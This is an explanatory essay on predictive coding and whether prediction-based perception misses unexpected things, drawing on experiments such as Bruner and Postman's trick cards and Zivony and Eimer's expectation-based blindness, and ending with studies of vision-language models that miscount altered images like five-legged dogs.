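# Why systems that perceive by predicting can miss the unexpected

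## How perception by prediction works, and the argument that it misses the new

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain perceives by constantly predicting what the eyes and ears are about to deliver, comparing the prediction with what arrives, and using the difference to correct itself. Neuroscientists and philosophers have taken a strong interest in it since about 2000. Many AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, similarly learn by predicting the next piece of their data and adjusting when the prediction is wrong.

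A person or program that perceives by predicting might overlook something it has never met, or mistake it for something familiar. It might instead be unusually good at noticing new things, because whatever it fails to predict produces an error. Psychologists have known for decades that people miss plainly visible objects they did not expect, which seems to support the first view. But people also miss plainly visible objects they are actively looking for, so being unexpected cannot be the only reason objects are missed.

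### Predict, compare, correct

Suppose someone walks into their kitchen at dusk and sees a dark, rounded shape on the counter where the kettle usually stands. The simplest predictive-coding system that could handle this has two levels. The lower level registers patches of light and dark, edges, and a little motion from the eyes. The upper level holds a hypothesis about what object is producing them, which at first is "kettle".

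The upper level sends a prediction down. If the hypothesis is a kettle, the prediction is a smooth outline, a handle on one side and no movement. The lower level subtracts the prediction from the input it received and sends only the remainder, called the *prediction error*, back up. If the error is close to zero, the hypothesis stays and the person sees a kettle. This time, the outline has two points at the top and one of them has just twitched, so the upper level shifts towards a hypothesis that would shrink the error. "Cat" predicts pointed ears and some movement, so the error falls and the person sees the neighbour's cat.

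The same errors also drive learning. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) describes perception as quick changes in the firing of neurons that reduce the current error, and learning as gradual changes in the connections between neurons that reduce the error on later occasions. After a few evenings, the prediction "cat" comes sooner. Action can also reduce the error, by moving the eyes or body so that the input matches the prediction.

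The cycle relies on a *generative model*, a model of how inputs arise that can predict inputs or assign probabilities to them. In the kitchen, the generative model is the knowledge that lets the system predict a smooth outline and a handle from "kettle". The *prior* is the probability the system assigns to a state of the world before the current input arrives. On the counter, "kettle" has a high prior and "cat" a low one, and on the garden wall the priors are reversed. *Precision* is the reliability the system assigns to a signal, formally the inverse of the signal's variance. At dusk the precision of vision drops, so the system gives the twitching ear less weight than it would at noon.

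The mathematics is easiest to state for a quantity, such as the distance to the shape. Let x be the input, μ the upper level's current estimate, g(μ) the input which that estimate predicts, and m the value the system expected beforehand. Perceiving then means finding the μ that makes this sum as small as possible:

E = ½ · [ π₁ · (x − g(μ))² + π₂ · (μ − m)² ]

The first term shrinks as the estimate fits the input better, and the second shrinks as the estimate gets closer to the prior expectation. The two weights, π₁ and π₂, are precisions, and the error with the larger weight has more influence on the estimate. On this theory, the brain has many such levels, each predicting the activity of the one below. The lowest levels represent fine local detail, and higher levels represent objects and whole scenes.

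### Where the idea came from

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that perception is unconscious inference. He observed that when people move their eyes, the world looks stationary even though the image sweeps across the retina, but when something presses on the eyeball from outside, the world appears to move. Helmholtz concluded that the brain predicts the visual effect of its own eye movements and cancels it, but has no such prediction for the outside push. Engineers later arrived at a similar method for saving bandwidth. They transmitted only the difference between each video frame and the one before, which amounts to predicting that nothing will change. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow applied the idea to nerve cells, whose firing uses energy that an animal should not waste on predictable signals. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs developed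 the idea for the retina in 1982, and David Mumford extended it to the whole cortex in 1992, though without simulations.

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard simulated perception by prediction in a small network. It reproduced a puzzling property of some cells in the visual cortex, which fire at a bar that ends just outside the patch of the visual field they respond to and go quiet if the bar continues. If these cells were simple feature detectors, as the older view held, nothing beyond their patch should affect them. In Rao and Ballard's network, higher levels predicted that the bar would continue, so a bar that stopped short produced an error. In a series of papers from 2003 on, Karl Friston recast the scheme as an approximation to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for combining prior probability with evidence. Philosophers, notably Andy Clark, adopted it as a general account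 of the mind. In this account, perception is a "controlled hallucination" that the brain generates and prediction errors constrain.

### Novel, unexpected, rare and unattended

Discussions of what predicting systems miss tend to slide between these four words, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from the slide.

A thing is *novel* if this particular observer or model has never met it before. It is *unexpected* if the observer gives it a low probability in this situation, whether or not they have met it before. The cat on the counter is unexpected but not novel. A thing is *rare* if it seldom occurs in the world, regardless of what the observer expects. A total solar eclipse is rare, but people who have gone out to watch one expect it to the minute. Buses are common in cities, but a bus in a swimming pool would be very unexpected. A thing is *unattended* if the observer is processing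 something else instead, however familiar and likely the thing may be.

In the best-known experiment in this area, published in 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a film of two teams passing a ball and to count the passes of the team in white shirts. An actor in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game, beat her chest and left. About half of the viewers failed to report her. The gorilla was unexpected but not a new kind of thing, since most adults know what one looks like. People often confuse the two and cite the result as blindness to the new. The gorilla was also unattended, and she was black while the viewers were following players in white. Viewers who followed the black-shirted team missed her less often, though she was presumably just as improbable to them, so low probability alone cannot explain the misses.

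### The argument that prediction hides the new

The worry becomes easier to test when it is split into steps:

1. Perception settles on the best available hypothesis, the one that combines a high prior with a good fit to the input.
2. Hypotheses and their priors come from past input.
3. Something the system has never met therefore has no hypothesis, or has one with a very low prior.
4. So the system settles on a familiar hypothesis that fits tolerably well, and treats the remaining mismatch as noise.

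If all four steps hold, the observer sees the new thing as an old thing, or sees nothing worth mentioning.

The vision scientists Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) make a similar argument in *Normal blindness*. They argue that people miss visible objects as a by-product of having a "limited-capacity prediction engine" for a visual system. They model recognition as a race in which evidence for several possible identities accumulates in parallel, and an identity wins once its evidence reaches a bound. Unlikely identities have high bounds, which keeps people from mistaking the letter A for the Matterhorn because their outlines are somewhat similar. But high bounds may also lead a radiologist to miss a finding nobody asked about, or a driver to miss a pedestrian in an odd place.

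This supports the first and fourth steps, but it is narrower than the full argument. Wolfe and colleagues write about unlikely things rather than novel ones, and they add that enough surprising data should be able to overturn the current hypothesis. Much of their explanation also does not depend on prediction. In their example, a person searches for a letter T among many Ls. About 17 letters lie close enough to the point of gaze to be recognised, and the gaze rests there for at most a quarter of a second. At 40 to 50 letters per second, about the highest rate anyone proposes, the person gets through 8 to 12 of them. At the 20 per second that Wolfe and colleagues find more plausible, the person gets through four or five. In such experiments, people typically miss a clearly visible T on 5 to 10 per cent of the trials that contain one, although the T is neither novel nor unexpected. Anyone who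 attributes misses to expectation has to subtract this background rate first.

The second step is true but proves less than it seems to. Past input supplies parts and ways of combining them, as well as whole objects. Nobody has seen a teapot with wings, but a person who came across one in good light would presumably perceive it correctly, because the lower levels of the generative model can already handle spouts and feathers. The argument applies only to inputs that the system cannot assemble from anything it has, and these may be fewer than the word "novel" suggests.

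The third step treats two very different situations as one. In the first, the system has the right hypothesis but gives it a low prior, so strong enough evidence can still lead the system to accept it, as happened with the cat. In the second, the system lacks the hypothesis altogether, and more evidence does not help until it learns one. Experiments on people mostly involve the first situation, because it is hard to find an object that an adult has no concept for.

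The fourth step, in which the system treats the mismatch as "noise", does not have to follow. When the error is large, the system can try another hypothesis or look again, and over time it can learn. It dismisses the mismatch only if the error is small or has low precision.

### The counterargument

The reply uses the same machinery:

1. A predictive system suppresses what it predicted and passes on what it failed to predict.
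2. It predicts a novel input badly.
3. A novel input therefore produces a large error, and errors are what drive revision and learning.

So the new thing ought to stand out more than anything else in view. This reasoning has a basis in information theory, where, as Millidge and colleagues put it, something that one could predict before observing it carries little information. For example, a camera that transmits only the differences between frames sends almost nothing while it films an empty corridor. When a person, a badger or an animal unknown to science walks in, it sends a burst of data in each case, because the camera has no hypotheses about animals.

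A system may predict a novel input well at some levels and badly at others. An unfamiliar animal standing still in long grass is mostly fur, shadow and outline, which the lower levels predict rather well. The error may be large only at the level of whole objects, where the system can remove most of it by classifying the animal as "some kind of deer".

Ordinary unpredictable things cause a different problem. Leaves flickering in the wind and static on an untuned television are nearly impossible to predict in detail, so they keep producing large errors without containing anything new. A system that treated every large error as a discovery would keep attending to the leaves, so it has to assign low precision to their errors. If something new appears among the leaves, its errors get the same low precision. This seems to be the main weakness of the counterargument. A large error makes it possible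 to notice something new, but the system also needs a way to tell meaningful errors from meaningless ones.

### Where an input can get lost

Both arguments start from the same cycle but reach opposite conclusions, so more reasoning about the cycle in general will not settle which is right. They differ on what happens to an input at four points: how the system interprets it, whether an error signal arises and persists, whether attention and the task let the input in, and whether the observer decides to report it.

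At the point of interpretation, the system accepts a familiar hypothesis because it fits well enough, and still takes the shape on the counter for a kettle. The system may also stop before identifying the object at all. Wolfe and colleagues describe an experiment where people searched arrays of photographs for both particular objects (this drink, this bell, this shoe) and any member of a category (any animal, any fruit, any game). People take longer to decide that something is a fruit than to recognise a particular drink. When the particular objects were much more common than the category members, people missed category members at seven times the rate of particular objects, though there was no reason to think they had picked them out for inspection less often. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that a timer runs for each inspected item, that people dismiss the item if they haven't identified it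 in time, and that quick successes with the easy targets shorten the timer. If this is right, people should miss a novel object even more often, because they have no ready identity for it.

The error signal can fail because it is small from the start, as with the well-predicted fur, or because it has too little precision to change anything. It might also arise in full but go no further, so that part of the brain registers a mismatch while the person notices nothing. Recordings are needed to tell whether real brains produce such signals, because the theory alone cannot.

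Attention and task can cause people to miss something unexpected even when they look at it. Wolfe and colleagues discuss a study in which radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, which are small, white and round. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, which was large, dark and irregular. Eye-tracking showed that the radiologists almost always looked at or near the gorilla, but they still missed it. One explanation is that searching for small white objects guided their attention away from it. Another is that they did attend to it but moved on before they had enough evidence to recognise it, because the threshold for recognising a gorilla in a lung is understandably high. The miss alone doesn't show whether the cause was attention or interpretation.

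People most often overlook the last point, the decision to report. Replying to Wolfe and colleagues in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) wrote that "failing to see" covers six different events. In three of them, perception itself falls short: vision delivers only a degraded version of the object, processes it without the person becoming conscious of it, or does not take it in at all. In the other three, the person sees the object but forgets it, lacks the confidence to mention it, or does not notice it, although philosophers dispute whether someone can see an object without noticing it. A driving-simulator study that Nartker and colleagues cite gives evidence of forgetting. Drivers waiting to pull out sometimes looked straight at an oncoming motorcycle and failed to report it, and these failures were associated with the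 number of head movements they made between looking and answering.

There is also experimental evidence for under-confidence. In Nartker and colleagues' experiments, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked whether the object had been on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue. They had taken in something about it but had set a high *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person demands before saying yes. Nartker and colleagues think caution explains only part of the effect, because inattention also weakens the evidence, which in turn encourages caution.

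The reason an object goes unreported matters in practice because it affects which remedy is likely to work. Instructions or incentives can shift an observer's criterion for reporting, and rehearsal can protect a memory. These measures would do little for an object that the visual system never resolved, so brighter clothing or a better search routine is more promising in that case.

### Which machines perceive by predicting

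Some artificial systems predict their input fairly literally. A next-frame predictor takes the video so far and predicts the next frame, and subtracting the prediction from the real frame gives an error for every pixel. A next-token predictor works on text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the less probable the actual one was, the larger the error. An autoencoder compresses its input into a compact code and tries to rebuild the input from the code, and its error is whatever it fails to rebuild. All three predict the input itself, so somebody could measure the mismatch and use it as a warning.

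Models trained to predict still differ from the brain as predictive coding describes it. Millidge and colleagues count the success of these models as support for the idea that predicting one's input is enough to learn rich representations, but they also point out that modern machine learning typically trains a network on one global error at its output, while predictive coding computes an error at every layer. Networks that closely follow the cortical scheme have mostly been small. The correcting step also usually stops once training ends. A language model given a bizarre sentence assigns it a low probability and continues with its connections unchanged. The sentence influences the tokens that come next, but nothing flags the sentence as unusual unless an engineer has added a component that monitors the probabilities.

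Unlike systems that perceive by predicting their input, an image classifier with a list of a thousand labels computes a score for each label and usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It does have learned expectations. If the cows in its training photographs mostly stood on grass, grass will count as evidence for "cow". But it has no predicted photograph to compare with the real one, so it has no prediction error about its input. Engineers train it using the gap between its answer and the correct label, which somebody has to supply. The claim that a novel thing has no hypothesis is literally true of a classifier, because an object outside the thousand labels has no label of its own and the probabilities still add up to one across the existing labels.

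Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, fall somewhere in between. The usual kind predicts the words of its answer but not the picture, so an oddity in the picture matters only to the extent that it changes which words come next.

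## When prior knowledge outweighs the input

An unexpected input can first get lost during interpretation. Prior knowledge makes perception quicker and usually more accurate, because the most likely reading of a blurred input tends to be the right one. But it also makes improbable things easier to misread. A simple calculation shows how large this effect is and when it disappears.

### The odds on a red six of spades

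Suppose an observer glimpses a playing card, a six of spades printed in red. The observer considers two hypotheses, that the card is an ordinary one seen badly or that it is a misprint. The observer expects one card in a thousand to be a misprint, so the prior odds of a misprint are 1 to 999. Suppose also that a glimpse like this one is 20 times as probable if the card is a misprint as if it is ordinary. By Bayes' rule, each such glimpse multiplies the odds of a misprint by 20.

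| Glimpses | Odds on a misprint | Probability of a misprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/999, about 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20/999, about 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 400/999, about 0.4 | 29% |
| 3 | 8,000/999, about 8 | 89% |

After one glimpse, the observer should still conclude that the card is very probably ordinary, even though that glimpse favoured the misprint by 20 to 1. If one ordinary card in 20 looks reddish in a brief flash, a thousand cards will produce about 50 false misprints and one real one. An observer who believed every first glimpse would therefore be wrong about 50 of every 51 apparent misprints. By the third glimpse, the evidence outweighs the prior, and the observer sees the misprint.

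The table is based on the assumption that each glimpse provides new evidence. If a reddish lamp makes black ink look red, it does so on every glimpse, so the second and third glimpses add almost no evidence to the first.

If the prior is zero, further glimpses never help, because each one multiplies the prior odds, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Someone whose prior rules out red spades will never see one, just as an image classifier never gives a label that isn't on its list.

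### Estimates that land in between

A card has to be one thing or another. With a quantity, such as a position or a shade of colour, the observer can settle on a value between the expected one and the observed one. The sum E from the previous section tells them where. When the estimate μ and the input x are on the same scale, so that g(μ) is just μ, the sum is smallest where the two pulls balance:

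π₁ · (x − μ) = π₂ · (μ − m)

Solving for μ gives

μ = m + K · (x − m), with K = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

The estimate starts at the expected value m and moves a fraction K of the way towards the input. K is the input's share of the total precision.

Someone expects a mug at its usual place on the shelf (m = 0), but visual input places it 10 centimetres to the right (x = 10). The prior has a variance of 1, so its precision is also 1. In dim light, vision has a variance of 4 and therefore a precision of 0.25. The weight on the input, K, is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.2, so the estimate is 2 centimetres. In good light, with the same mug and the same expectation, the variance of vision falls to 0.25 and its precision rises to 4. K is then 4 divided by 5, or 0.8, and the estimate is 8 centimetres.

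K does not depend on the size of the discrepancy, so the formula shifts the estimate by the same fraction of the discrepancy whether a mug is half a centimetre or 10 centimetres from its usual place. But 10 centimetres is ten prior standard deviations, which should make an observer suspect that somebody has moved the mug. To conclude that the old expectation no longer applies, the observer needs a second hypothesis ("somebody moved it") and has to compare odds again.

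### Bruner and Postman's playing cards

In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour. The researchers had swapped the colours with poster paint, and had also painted the ordinary red cards so that all the reds would match. Each student saw five cards, one after another, with one to four of them miscoloured. A tachistoscope, which displays a picture for a precisely set time, showed each card three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to one second. After each exposure, the student reported what they had seen or thought they had seen. A card counted as recognised once the student had identified it correctly twice in a row.

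Students needed to see ordinary cards for 28 milliseconds on average to recognise them, and trick cards for 114 milliseconds, about four times as long. They recognised every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise one in ten trick cards after a second.

The wrong reports are more informative than the delay. Twenty-seven of the 28 students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one at least once. Shown a red six of spades, a student might confidently report "the six of spades" or "the six of hearts". Bruner and Postman called this *dominance* because one feature of the card overrode the other, and most students consistently favoured either the colour or the shape. Given the odds, this error is expected for the first glimpse or two, when the likeliest ordinary card is still more probable than the trick card. Vision-language models make a seemingly similar mistake when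 they count four legs in a picture of a five-legged dog.

Half of the students also gave what Bruner and Postman called *compromise* reports of the red trick cards. They saw red spades and clubs as brown, purple or "rusty black", and one described "the six of clubs illuminated by red light". The paint cannot explain this, since the ordinary hearts and diamonds had the same paint and only 15 per cent of students saw those in odd colours. The precision formula would produce something like a purple spade, because its estimate falls between the expected black and the red on the card. Only 11 per cent of students gave compromise reports for black hearts and diamonds, and the formula may also account for this difference. Bruner and Postman guessed that black looks more stable than red in a very brief flash. If so, the red input had lower precision, and expectation could shift the estimate further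 from it.

Sixteen students at some point could not tell what the card was at all, which never happened with an ordinary card. One of them said, at 300 milliseconds, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!" Neither calculation predicts this confusion. Around the second glimpse, the odds don't strongly favor either alternative, but both alternatives remain clear.

Six students who called a red spade a heart or a black heart a spade noticed that something was wrong, but complained that the symbols were upside down. A spade looks like an upside-down heart to someone who is convinced that it is a heart. Four of the six later recognised their card, and the other two never did. An observer can therefore notice a mismatch and still not correct the interpretation, if they attribute the mismatch to the wrong feature.

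Students recognised trick cards more easily once they had seen one. The threshold was 360 milliseconds when the first card of the session was a trick card, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with the apparatus is not the main reason, since students who had practised only on ordinary cards did no better than beginners (420 milliseconds, not reliably different from 360). The pattern fits a rising prior. If a student who began with odds of 1 to 999 for a trick card raises them to 1 to 19 after seeing a couple, a single glimpse that favours a trick card by 20 to 1 is enough to make it more likely than an ordinary one. The exact thresholds call for some caution. Three of the four are higher than the overall average of 114 milliseconds, which is odd, and Bruner and Postman acknowledge that their design mixed up experience with the position and difficulty of the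 cards.

The students who never recognised a card are harder to fit into the calculation. In six instances, a student kept naming an ordinary card for more than 50 exposures, practically the whole series. If an observer starts at 1 to 999 and still favours the ordinary card after 50 glimpses, each glimpse must provide evidence weaker than 1.15 to 1 on average. That is hard to believe of exposures lasting half a second or more. Either these students gave red spades a prior of practically zero, or they had stopped treating each exposure as fresh evidence. Bruner and Postman favoured something like the second explanation. They thought a hypothesis becomes fixed after very little confirmation, and that a wrong reading of a trick card keeps receiving some because hearts and spades have similar shapes.

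They also described the students' behaviour as resistance to the unexpected. This is the weakest part of the paper, because an observer who had a low prior for red spades but no resistance to them would also be slow to see one. FORRT's *ON THE PERCEPTION OF INCONGRUITY*, the study's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. The entry quotes their conclusion that the findings "are inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". The 1949 study also relied on 28 students' spoken reports, so it cannot separate what they saw from what they named. Someone who glimpsed a reddish spade may well answer "six of spades" because that is the nearest real card.

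### Expected pictures appear sooner

Researchers can avoid the naming problem by timing when a picture becomes visible to the observer, whatever the observer would call it. Pinto, van Gaal and colleagues (2015) did this in *Expectations accelerate entry of visual stimuli into awareness* to test two views of awareness that closely match the argument and counterargument of the previous section. On the first view, people become aware of a thing when the input confirms a prediction, so they should see expected pictures sooner, because a strong prior needs less evidence. On the second, they become aware of it when the input violates a prediction, so they should see unexpected pictures sooner.

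Participants looked through a stereoscope, which showed each eye a different image. One eye received flickering patterns, which tend to suppress what the other eye sees. The other eye received a face or a house that began at zero contrast and strengthened over 6.5 seconds while the patterns faded. Participants pressed the space bar as soon as either picture became visible. Before each trial they read the word "face", "house" or "neutral". After "face", a face followed on 74 per cent of trials, a house on 10 per cent and no picture on the rest.

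People pressed sooner for expected pictures than for unexpected ones. They used the same key for faces and houses, so the cue could not have prepared one particular response. The result held in a second experiment, in which participants had to check that the picture was a face or a house before pressing. A third experiment tested whether the word "face" simply brings faces to mind. Arbitrary symbols that reliably predicted the picture also made it appear sooner, while the words "face" and "house" gave no overall advantage when they no longer predicted the picture. The words did help for about the first 30 trials, so participants seem to have arrived with an association and unlearned it within minutes.

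Expectation made no such difference when the experimenters removed the flickering patterns and showed the picture at full strength. Pinto and colleagues take this as a sign that expectation matters mainly when the input is ambiguous, which is what the precision formula implies. They also mention another possible explanation. With a clear picture, people may already be pressing about as fast as they can, so expectation couldn't make them any faster.

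Other experiments found the opposite. Mudrik and colleagues reported that odd scenes, such as a person putting a chess board into an oven, broke through the flicker sooner than normal ones, and Sklar and colleagues reported the same for odd phrases such as "I ironed coffee". Pinto and colleagues reply that a chess board differs from a tray of biscuits in visual detail as well as plausibility, and that small visual differences can change how well the flicker suppresses a picture. Their own design reduces this problem because the same photograph of a face is expected on one trial and unexpected on another. It is more vulnerable to shifts in the criterion, since a picture can break through in pieces and a person waiting for a face may press at the first hint of an eye. On trials without a picture, participants pressed about equally often whether the cue was predictive or neutral. This is evidence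 against a general readiness to press, but the experimenters concede that it does not rule out a subtler one.

In these experiments, everybody eventually saw the unexpected picture, but with a delay. Such a delay causes an observer to miss an object only if the object disappears before they see it.

### When the category changes without warning

In *Expectation-based blindness*, Zivony and Eimer (2022) showed participants letters and digits one at a time in the centre of a screen, at ten per second, with each visible for about 50 milliseconds. The participants had to identify the last character, which had a circle round it. It was followed immediately by a mask, a jumble of overlaid characters that cuts short the processing of whatever came before. Participants then picked the circled character from three options, with no time pressure.

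For half of the 128 people in the first experiment, the circled character was a letter on the first 19 trials and a digit on the next six. The other half had digits first and then letters. Accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the trial before the switch to 79.7 per cent on the switch trial, when 18 fewer people answered correctly. On the following trial it was back at 93.8 per cent.

Unlike the viewers who missed the gorilla while counting passes, these participants were looking straight at the target, had no other task, and were waiting for the circle. Every stream had contained letters and digits in roughly equal numbers, so neither category was new to them, and only the category of the circled character was unexpected.

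The first digit target after 19 letter targets is surprising both because digits are an unexpected category and because that particular item has never been the target. Zivony and Eimer separated these two kinds of surprise in their second experiment, with 150 people. They told participants which three letters were the likely targets and used only those for 19 trials. Half of the participants then got a digit, and half got a letter from outside the three. Accuracy dropped for the digits but did not drop reliably for the new letters.

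The third experiment repeated the comparison with 335 people, who saw photographs of human faces, animal faces and houses for 66 milliseconds each. Accuracy fell when the target changed from animals to humans or from humans to animals. As before, it did not fall reliably when the target changed from one set of human faces to another set that had never been targets. The drop was steeper from animals to humans, but part of it occurred because human faces were harder to identify throughout. The change from humans to animals is better evidence because people did worse even though the new category was easier, but the result is statistically weaker (p = 0.031, one-sided test).

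The 613 people in these experiments missed targets because they expected a different category, and novelty itself did not measurably impair detection. People noticed an unfamiliar face when they were expecting a human face. They were more likely to miss a digit when they were expecting a letter, even though every participant had seen digits many thousands of times.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that prediction hides the new, but another version could still be true. The new items were new only as targets or as members of a very familiar category, so participants already had all the parts and concepts they needed. An object that belongs to no category the observer knows would be both novel and outside the expected category. These experiments suggest that being outside the expected category would make it harder to perceive, but they didn't test whether its novelty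 would make it harder still.

### Attention, memory or guessing

Expecting a letter may make people attend to letters, in which case missing the digits would be another failure of attention. Zivony and Eimer tested one form of this explanation, that expecting a letter helped participants pick the right moment in the stream. With 150 more people, they made the circle appear 50 milliseconds before the target, so that the circle alone marked the right moment. The result did not change. Accuracy fell from 78.7 per cent to 58.7 per cent when a digit replaced a letter, then returned to 78.7 per cent. With a new letter, accuracy went from 74.7 per cent to 70.7 per cent, then to 78.7 per cent. That small dip amounted to three people out of 75 and was not reliable.

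In *A dissociation between the effects of expectations and attention*, Zivony and Eimer (2024) tested the effect of expectation more generally in four experiments with 15 people each. A single surprise trial gives only one measurement per person, which is too little to track attention, so they made one category of target more likely rather than certain. The target was a letter in 75 per cent of trials in some blocks and a digit in 75 per cent of trials in others. In all four experiments, participants identified targets more often when their category was likelier. In the first, they identified 62.5 per cent of digits when digits were likely and 46.3 per cent when they were not. For letters, the figures were 67.9 and 59.7 per cent.

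That experiment also confirms that people were predicting categories. There were 24 possible letters and only 8 digits, so in the blocks where letters were likely, each letter was as probable as each digit, at about 3 per cent. Participants still did better with letters in those blocks than in blocks where digits were likely. The larger effect for digits suggests that the probability of individual characters also played some part.

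The remaining experiments paired expectation with a separate measure of attention. In one, a grey circle flashed on one of two side-by-side streams just before the target appeared, drawing attention there by reflex. People identified 79.4 per cent of targets in the flashed stream and 63.0 per cent in the other, which showed that the flash had drawn attention. If expected targets did better because they attracted attention, their advantage should have shrunk in the flashed stream, where attention already was. It stayed the same size, and the data favoured no interaction over an interaction by about 17 to 1. In another experiment, red distractors on either side drew attention away and left people worse at identifying a target 200 milliseconds later. This lapse affected expected and unexpected targets alike, and distractors from the expected category made it no worse.

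In the last experiment, Zivony and Eimer recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The N2pc, a component of the signal that appears when attention settles on an object, was practically identical for expected and unexpected targets (−1.50 and −1.53 microvolts). The P3, a later component, did depend on expectation. It is linked to an item's entry into working memory, the short-term store from which people make their reports. Each experiment had only fifteen people, and most of the argument depends on finding no difference. But three quite different measures of attention gave the same result, and the effect of expectation appeared each time.

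So expectation seems to act after attention has reached an item, when the item either enters working memory or doesn't. Zivony and Eimer propose that expectation changes the threshold for entry, so that an expected item gets in on less evidence. This closely resembles the race that Wolfe and colleagues describe, in which unlikely identities have higher bounds. It is also the odds calculation with a time limit, because at ten items per second the mask arrives before the viewer can get the second glimpse that an unexpected digit needs.

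On this account "blindness" may be the wrong word, because a person might see the digit for an instant and fail to store it. In an earlier study by Chen and Wyble, people who had just used a target's category to find it often could not name that category when unexpectedly asked. They seem to have failed to keep information that they did not expect to need. That kind of forgetting is less plausible in Zivony and Eimer's experiments, where participants answered the same question on every trial and knew they had to remember the circled character. Still, they could have seen the character and failed to store it, and accuracy scores cannot distinguish that from failing to see it.

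Persuh and Melara (2016), in *Barack Obama Blindness (BOB)*, tried to rule out forgetting as an explanation. Twenty people compared pairs of coloured squares at the edges of the display on three trials. On the fourth, the face of Barack Obama, then US president, appeared alone in the centre for 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask. When asked immediately whether anything new had appeared, 12 of the 20 said no, and only one of those 12 then picked Obama out of four pictures. When the face appeared again on the next trial, 19 of the 20 noticed it. In an earlier version, which used a simple shape instead of the face and a harder comparison task, 10 of 20 people noticed nothing new.

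Persuh and Melara conclude that this was a true absence of conscious perception. Slow forgetting is unlikely because the question came promptly. But participants could have seen the item briefly and not remembered it, because the mask erased it before it could enter memory, which takes a fraction of a second. The experiment is also a poor guide to the effect of expectation alone, because participants had prepared for two objects away from the centre, so their attention was probably in the wrong place.

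Response bias is the easiest rival explanation to address. If people who missed the target merely guessed in line with their expectations, they would name letters when the target was a digit, and accuracy would fall without any change in what they saw. They couldn't do this in Zivony and Eimer's experiments, because all three response options after a digit target were digits. The 2024 study offered all 32 characters after every trial, so biased guessing was possible. The P3 is more useful evidence there, because it reflects whether an item entered working memory and is not sensitive to how people choose a response afterwards. Further analyses of the answers also led Zivony and Eimer to reject response bias, as well as the idea that a target is simply easier to identify when it repeats the previous target's category.

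### How much an expectation costs

Zivony and Eimer report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on surprise trials, and they contrast this with typical experiments on inattentional blindness, where more than half of the observers miss the object. The comparison somewhat understates the effect, because their participants chose among three options and could guess correctly a third of the time. If everyone who missed the target guessed at random, true identification fell from about 91 to 70 per cent in the first experiment and from about 68 to 38 per cent in the control experiment. *Exploring the role of expectations and stimulus relevance on stimulus-specific neural representations* describes a similar gap in a related experiment, in which people had to catch the second of two targets in a rapid stream. Participants correctly reported 59 per cent of expected second targets and 39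 per cent of unexpected ones.

Even after the correction for guessing, most people in the first experiment identified an unexpected character shown for a twentieth of a second. One surprise was enough to remove the handicap, since accuracy recovered on the next trial. Bruner and Postman's students adapted more slowly, over two or three trick cards, perhaps because they had not known that a red spade was possible, whereas a digit after 19 letters is only unlikely.

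## Vision-language models that answer from stored knowledge

The people in those experiments had a fraction of a second to take in something unexpected. Vision-language models get a sharp picture that doesn't disappear, but when shown a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has, they may still answer "four".

### How the usual answer gets its advantage

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches together with the question and produces its answer one token at a time.

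Developers usually train the language model on a huge amount of text before they connect it to the encoder. By then it assigns a high probability to "four" after a question about a dog's legs. Further training on pictures does little to change this, because almost every dog in them has four legs. The model can answer correctly just by recognising the dog, so training does not favour counting. Captions rarely help the model learn to count either, since people seldom mention how many legs a dog has. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes gaps of this kind to *reporting bias*, and tests counting as one of the kinds of reasoning that this bias makes scarce in training text.

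### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on *counterfactual images*, which show a familiar thing with one defining feature changed. To make the animal pictures, they had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals and an image generator draw each one from the side. They then told the generator to add a leg, checked the edited pictures by hand, and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They altered car and shoe logos in a similar way, and used computer code to draw flags, game boards, optical illusions and grids. They made each picture in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

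The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Before testing, Vo and colleagues wrote down the answer that someone relying on common knowledge would give. The *bias rate* is the share of all answers that match this expected answer.

| Task | What the experimenters changed | Correct | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, circle, curve or similar element | 6.13% | 92.99% |
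| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Half redrawn so that the textbook answer is wrong | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

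The illusion questions distort the overall figures because they are yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50 per cent, and because half of the drawings were the original illusions, for which the textbook answer is right. Without the illusion questions, average accuracy is about 11 per cent and the bias rate is about 80 per cent. The models answered 78.02 per cent of questions correctly for the original illusions and 23.74 per cent for the redrawn versions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the redrawn versions.

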